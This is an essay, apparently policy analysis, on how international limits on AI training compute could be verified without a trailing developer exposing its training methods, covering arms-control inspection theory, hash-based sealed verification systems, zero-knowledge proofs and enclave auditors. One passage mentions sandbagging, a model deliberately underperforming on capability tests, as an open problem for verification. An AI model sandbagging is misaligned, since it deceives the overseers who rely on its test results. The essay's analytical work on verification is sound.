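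In this respect a leading AI developer looks more like Princeton. It trains new models all the time, and the same chips can usually run both the old method and the new one, so it can adopt a better way to compress the attention cache or clean the data without scrapping a data centre. The centrifuge case therefore gives a trailing developer little reason to expect its rival to be slow. Methods tied to particular hardware, such as DeepSeek's tuning for Huawei's chips, are closer to the centrifuge, because a leader would have to replace working equipment to benefit from them.

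The centrifuge weakens the argument that leaders will be the most eager to adopt an efficient method because it saves them the most money. The AEC had enormous electricity bills and a machine that could have cut them, yet it still relied mostly on the process it knew. An AI leader with plenty of chips and a recipe that works could make the same mistake, but it would find out within a model generation or two, whereas the diffusion plants lasted for decades.

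## Can an agreement be checked without exposing training methods?

Training methods matter more once an agreement limits compute. In the earlier example, the leader had 10 units of compute and methods worth a factor of 2, while the trailing developer had 1 unit and methods worth a factor of 3, so the leader was ahead 20 to 3. If an agreement caps every training run at 1 unit, the leader's best run is worth 2 and the trailing developer's is worth 3. The trailing developer is now ahead only because of its methods. If it then has to disclose them while the leader keeps its own methods secret, the leader can combine both, and its best run is worth 6.

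A real cap would equalize developers less than this. The leader could still do ten capped runs at once, use its spare chips for experiments, or let its finished models reason for longer. But any remaining differences in what a single run can produce would come mainly from methods and data.

A fixed cap also permits more capable models every year, because methods keep improving. A leader that has given up its advantage in chips will want to know how fast its rival's methods are improving, and the rival will have even more reason to keep that secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers and search warrants but also reviews of training code.

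Some American sceptics think a slowdown would favour China in any case. An article from NIPP, an American institute for national-security policy, argues that China gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. The arithmetic partly supports this, since the cap in the example reduces the leader's advantage tenfold whichever side has the better methods. A trailing developer might therefore accept some loss of secrecy in return for a cap, because it would be behind by 6 to 3 after one-sided disclosure, compared with 20 to 3 with no agreement. The danger is that the leader learns the methods and then leaves the agreement. With all its chips and both sets of methods, it would be ahead by 60 to 3.

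### Why inspections can wreck an agreement

Arms races are costly for both sides, yet states seldom agree to limit arms. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is partly because inspections can reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating alone can't explain the lack of agreements, they argue, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

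Monitoring under a deal must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather break the deal and use what it has learned. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman express the first condition as an inequality. In slightly simplified notation, a deal without inspections is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what a state risks by arming in secret. S is the surplus the deal creates, which the other side can use to reward compliance. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The right side is the temptation to arm, which equals the gain G from being newly armed times the chance of success, minus the cost k of trying. δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

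Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 0.1, and ignore the discount. The temptation is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4, and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so the deal holds if the other side would detect cheating at least one time in three. If satellites and spies would detect it only one time in five, the state has to let inspectors in. But inspectors also improve the other side's prospects in a war or an arms race, and if those prospects improve enough, the other side will prefer to break the deal.

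Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three contexts that together account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to accept broad limits without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the building of large warships, which states could check through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The few that included inspections were reached when both sides thought the inspections would reveal little.

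### Is a training method like a military secret?

A training method fits this model, because access to it improves the inspecting side's position. Losing a method is in some ways worse than losing a military secret. A developer can't take a method back after the inspectors leave, whereas an army can move its missiles or repair a weak defence. The leader can also use the method in peacetime, for every AI model it trains.

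In other ways, developers have less to lose from disclosure than the military cases suggest. Saddam Hussein feared for his regime, whereas many training methods give a developer only a few months' head start. Developers can also compensate each other by exchanging methods, which improves both sides' models, while armies that reveal their weak points to each other both become easier to attack. The military cases are therefore most relevant to one-sided inspections, and to contests in which a few months' lead could be decisive.

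The warship agreement suggests that states will find it easiest to limit what they can count from outside, which for AI means chips and data centres. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with some preparation, the foreseeable problems of monitoring very large training runs through hardware are mostly ones that nuclear arms control has solved. It favours hardware partly because algorithms and data are harder to track. But better training methods undermine an agreement that covers only hardware.

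### What analysts can learn from ordinary data

Records that contain no training methods can still reveal sensitive information. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare all training runs above a certain size and let monitors check them. A series of compute totals may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in the series may reveal chip failures. An analyst who combines these totals with power use, satellite images, hiring and publications might work out when the next model is due. The monitored country also has to worry that its rival will store the data and later use better AI systems to learn more from it.

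Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Better analysis helps detect a forbidden run, but it also extracts more secrets from the same records. The monitored side responds by providing less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. The other side then demands more access, which would expose more secrets.

Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system must separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they don't need is not enough. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he says it does not show that a whole agreement could meet the requirement against a hostile state, a claim he calls conjecture.

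Filtering also works only if the secret is separate from the evidence. That is true of a rule about the size of a training run. But if the rule forbids research into more efficient training, as Barnett's proposal does, the method itself is the evidence, so no filter can hide one and show the other.

### Checking records without handing them over

Engineers have proposed ways to meet Daley's requirement where the evidence and the secret can be separated. One detailed design is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The design relies on hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a set of data. The same data always give the same hash, and in practice nobody can find different data that match it or work back from the hash to the data. A developer can therefore hand over the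 hash of a record today and prove later that the record has not changed, without showing the record.

The system would work as follows:

1. Simple devices on the cables into and out of a group of AI servers compute hashes of everything that passes.
2. The hashes travel over an optical fibre that splits in two, so both sides receive them. The developer recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the devices sent nothing else.
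3. The developer keeps the records and writes a list of which hashes belong to which files.
4. Later, the other side chooses some of the hashes at random.
5. The developer feeds the matching records into a sealed set of computers at its own site. Each side has a computer there that it trusts. Both computers check the records against the hashes, repeat the computation and test it against the agreed rules.
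6. If the two computers agree, the result leaves the site. If they find no violation, the result need only list the hashes they checked.

The developer fails the check if its records are missing or don't match their hashes. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the developer may have described the work falsely, or the equipment may be faulty. If the two computers produce different results, no result is released and an investigation begins.

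Random samples are enough because a single detection exposes a state that is cheating secretly. Suppose 1% of the records come from forbidden work. A check of 300 random records will include at least one of those about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). In Coe and Vaynman's terms, sampling raises τ without showing the other side the rest of the records.

The training code and data enter a computer that the rival built, so the developer protects them by controlling what comes out. It monitors the outgoing fibre through a splitter. Its own equipment also converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and can randomise the timing, so that the rival's computer can't hide a message in the colour or rhythm of the light. The computer can still leak one bit of information each time it fails on purpose, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults.

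*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tests a related design, in which an AI auditor runs inside an enclave, a protected part of a chip that hides its contents from the rest of the computer. The auditor reads private code and answers questions about it with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits, or about ten letters of ordinary text. In tests on the code behind 21 computer science papers, the system could distinguish the right code from the wrong code.

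Eighty bits are far too few to reveal a model's weights, but they are enough to reveal a small training trick. For example, *DAPO* raised one of GRPO's limits from 20% to 28%, and seven yes-or-no answers can identify the new value among about a hundred whole percentages. A developer with valuable short secrets therefore needs a say in which questions the auditor may answer, as well as how many. Cankaya's design partly provides this, because the two sides agree in advance on the form of the result and both sign the software that produces it.

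*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that the checks take place in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard and that neither can see inside. The developer would commit to its records by hash, using either security features that some leading AI chips already have or new devices in the network, and then send the records to the neutral site in encrypted form. Cankaya's design keeps the records at the developer's own site and does not let them leave even when encrypted. That is a considerable advantage for a trailing developer worried about exposing its methods, although the rival's computer still has to be in the building.

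### Proving a computation without showing it

Cankaya would replace the sealed computers with zero-knowledge proofs if these become practical. A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that lets anyone check that a computation followed its stated steps, without revealing the private inputs. The rival's computer would then not have to process the developer's code or data.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* how such proofs work for neural networks. The developer first commits to the model and the data with short fingerprints. It writes the computation as a very large set of equations covering every intermediate value. The verifier then sends random challenges, and if the equations don't hold, the developer will almost certainly answer one of them wrongly. One common technique checks a long sum by halving the number of terms in each round, so about a billion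 terms take only 30 rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the developer proves that its values appear in a table fixed beforehand.

Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow. According to Xia and colleagues, proving that a model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens correctly takes about 13 minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip. For one step of a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model, producing the proof takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

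If ordinary training had the same overhead, proving all of DeepSeek-V3's 57-day run on the chips that trained it would take more than 150 years. Proving a random sample of one step in a thousand would only double the computing needed for the run, and proving one in 100,000 would add about 1%. Cankaya thinks states and companies will accept a checking system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

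Proofs are also getting faster to produce. *Sable* (2026) reports a system that needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than the one behind the 13-minute figure, though part of the improvement comes from a faster chip. Sable's proofs don't yet hide private data, which they would need to do to keep training methods secret. *Sable* also describes another system, FlashProve, that does hide it and runs at a similar speed. But these figures are for running a model, and training involves more computation and more intermediate values to prove.

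*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only how well the finished model performs, not how it was trained. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The main proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof reveals nothing about the training method, but it can't show how much compute the training took.

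Another option that takes little compute is to repeat a few training steps, as *OVIG* (2026) does, allowing for small numerical differences between runs. But whoever repeats a step needs its inputs. *Training Witnesses* (2026), which aims to leak very little, still assumes a trusted verifier who has the model's full starting state. A rival country is not a trusted verifier, so it would have to do this kind of check inside something like Cankaya's sealed computers.

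### Which rules need the details?

How much a developer has to expose depends on the rule being checked. The table separates what a check has to examine, possibly in a sealed environment, from what the other side has to learn.

| Rule | What the check examines | What the other side has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Declare training runs above a threshold | Compute used, and evidence that no run is missing | The size of the declared runs |
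| Keep all runs below a threshold | The same | Yes or no |
| Use only approved models | The identity of the model and its test results | Yes or no |
| Ban certain uses | Samples of requests and answers | Yes or no |
| Lower the threshold as methods improve | How much capability the allowed compute now buys | Some measure of efficiency |
| Ban research into more efficient training | Code, experiments and interviews | Enough about the method to judge it |

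The first two rules are about compute totals, but a declared total is not enough to enforce them. Cankaya doubts that totals, or the split between training and other uses, would reveal covert development, so he wants evidence about every job. The other side would still see only the total or the verdict. An add-on processor in a tamper-proof case could perhaps collect some of this evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design that would count a chip's operations and keep hashes of the training data.

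Rules about use also require details, but of requests and answers, so a trailing developer could comply without revealing how it trains.

Lowering the threshold is harder because the parties need to know how fast methods improve. They could avoid requiring disclosure by agreeing on a schedule in advance. If they divided a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP by three every year, it would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. A run the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴, would be legal after two years but not after three. But estimates of yearly progress range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold, so the cap could easily fall far too slowly or too fast.

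The parties could also test each developer's models in a sealed environment and learn only whether any model had passed an agreed level of capability. A rival would learn from a positive result roughly how much the developer can do with the allowed compute, but not how the developer does it. The test would have to be reliable, but Harack and colleagues count sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, among the open problems.

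The last rule has no comparable solution. An auditor who reports that a developer is working on a forbidden efficiency method has to reveal something about the method, at least if the developer disputes the finding.

### What nobody has shown between hostile states

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion even on the pessimistic assumption that algorithms improve rapidly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also think verification could eventually work, but many of the technologies they describe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still need to be built or tested against determined attackers.

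The demonstrations so far have involved willing partners. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) cites one by OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology, with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Rowstron's test used public code and treated it as private. It also relied on outside AI companies' models to read the code, and Rowstron acknowledges that those companies see some of it. DeepSeek would probably not accept an auditor that sent its training code to OpenAI or Google.

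Chip security has a similar gap. Cloud companies already use enclaves to keep their customers' data apart, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that these are much weaker than they would need to be against a state with physical access to the chips. It also reports that the gap is narrowing.

Cankaya's design is also less developed for training, and his worked example follows a request to a finished model. His devices sit on the outer cables, while most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the group. To confirm what such a run did, the sealed computers would have to repeat parts of it and get matching results, which is difficult because different chips can round numbers slightly differently. Cankaya cites a system that gets identical results from different Nvidia chips, but it uses 32-bit numbers and runs a model rather than training one. DeepSeek did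 most of V3's heavy arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, so a checker might need either the same kind of chip or some tolerance for small differences.

The design also covers only sites the other side knows about. A commenter in the discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* objected that both sides would at least need a trustworthy way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that this problem is very important but left it out of the design, considering it more political than technical.

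Even if the equipment works, a mismatch it reports might mean cheating, a software error or a damaged chip. The agreement will soon collapse if the parties treat every mismatch as a violation, but it will deter nobody if they excuse every one as a fault. Cankaya wants them to agree beforehand on how to investigate, which could mean several stages of further disclosure, so a false alarm could expose a trailing developer's methods.

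Governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, though neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections. Daley cites the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's idea that opponents of an agreement can always point to the remaining doubt and demand more. Coe and Vaynman think such domestic fights happen mostly because stricter monitoring isn't safe, and that a government could satisfy its sceptics if it were. Better sealed environments would help a lot if Coe and Vaynman are right, but if Gallagher is right, sceptics might just make different demands.

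### Can the weaker side trust the equipment?

Less advanced chip factories are not a great handicap under Cankaya's design, because the parts that each side has to trust completely do simple jobs, such as computing hashes and comparing bits. These parts control the faster, harder-to-secure hardware that repeats the computation. Harack and colleagues note that verification devices outside the AI chip don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so China could make its own. A developer in a country without chip factories would have to rely on an ally, because Cankaya treats any chip that a side did not make at home as untrusted.

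Designs that use the security features of AI chips are worse for the trailing side. A Chinese developer that relied on the features in Nvidia's H100 would have to trust an American chip to keep its methods secret from Americans. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist the suppliers' own governments. American inspectors would presumably have the same worry about Huawei's chips.

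The trailing side also has more to check. Suppose a forbidden run would take up 10% of the trailing side's computing but only 1% of the leader's, because the leader has ten times as much. To have a 95% chance of catching such a run, the leader needs about 30 random samples of the trailing side's computing, while the trailing side needs about 300 of the leader's. The trailing side would have to repeat ten times as many jobs with a tenth of the chips. This matters little if each sample is small, but it could take a lot of computing if each check means repeating a long stretch of training.

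If better AI extracts more from compliance data, as Daley argues, the side with the stronger models will learn more from the same records. It may also be better at finding flaws in the other side's equipment. A trailing developer therefore has a stronger interest than the leader in a system that releases very little information, even when both follow the same rules.

The choice of inspectors also affects whether training methods stay secret. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that the type of inspection depends mainly on how many parties an agreement has, and that institutional bodies play a disproportionately large part in inspections between adversaries. If the United States and China inspected each other directly, DeepSeek's inspectors would come from the government of its main rivals. An international body would not necessarily be safer. *An International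 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would set up a joint technical body whose staff would face criminal penalties for leaks. But it would also require that body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered, so a method would stay secret only if the inspectors never received it.
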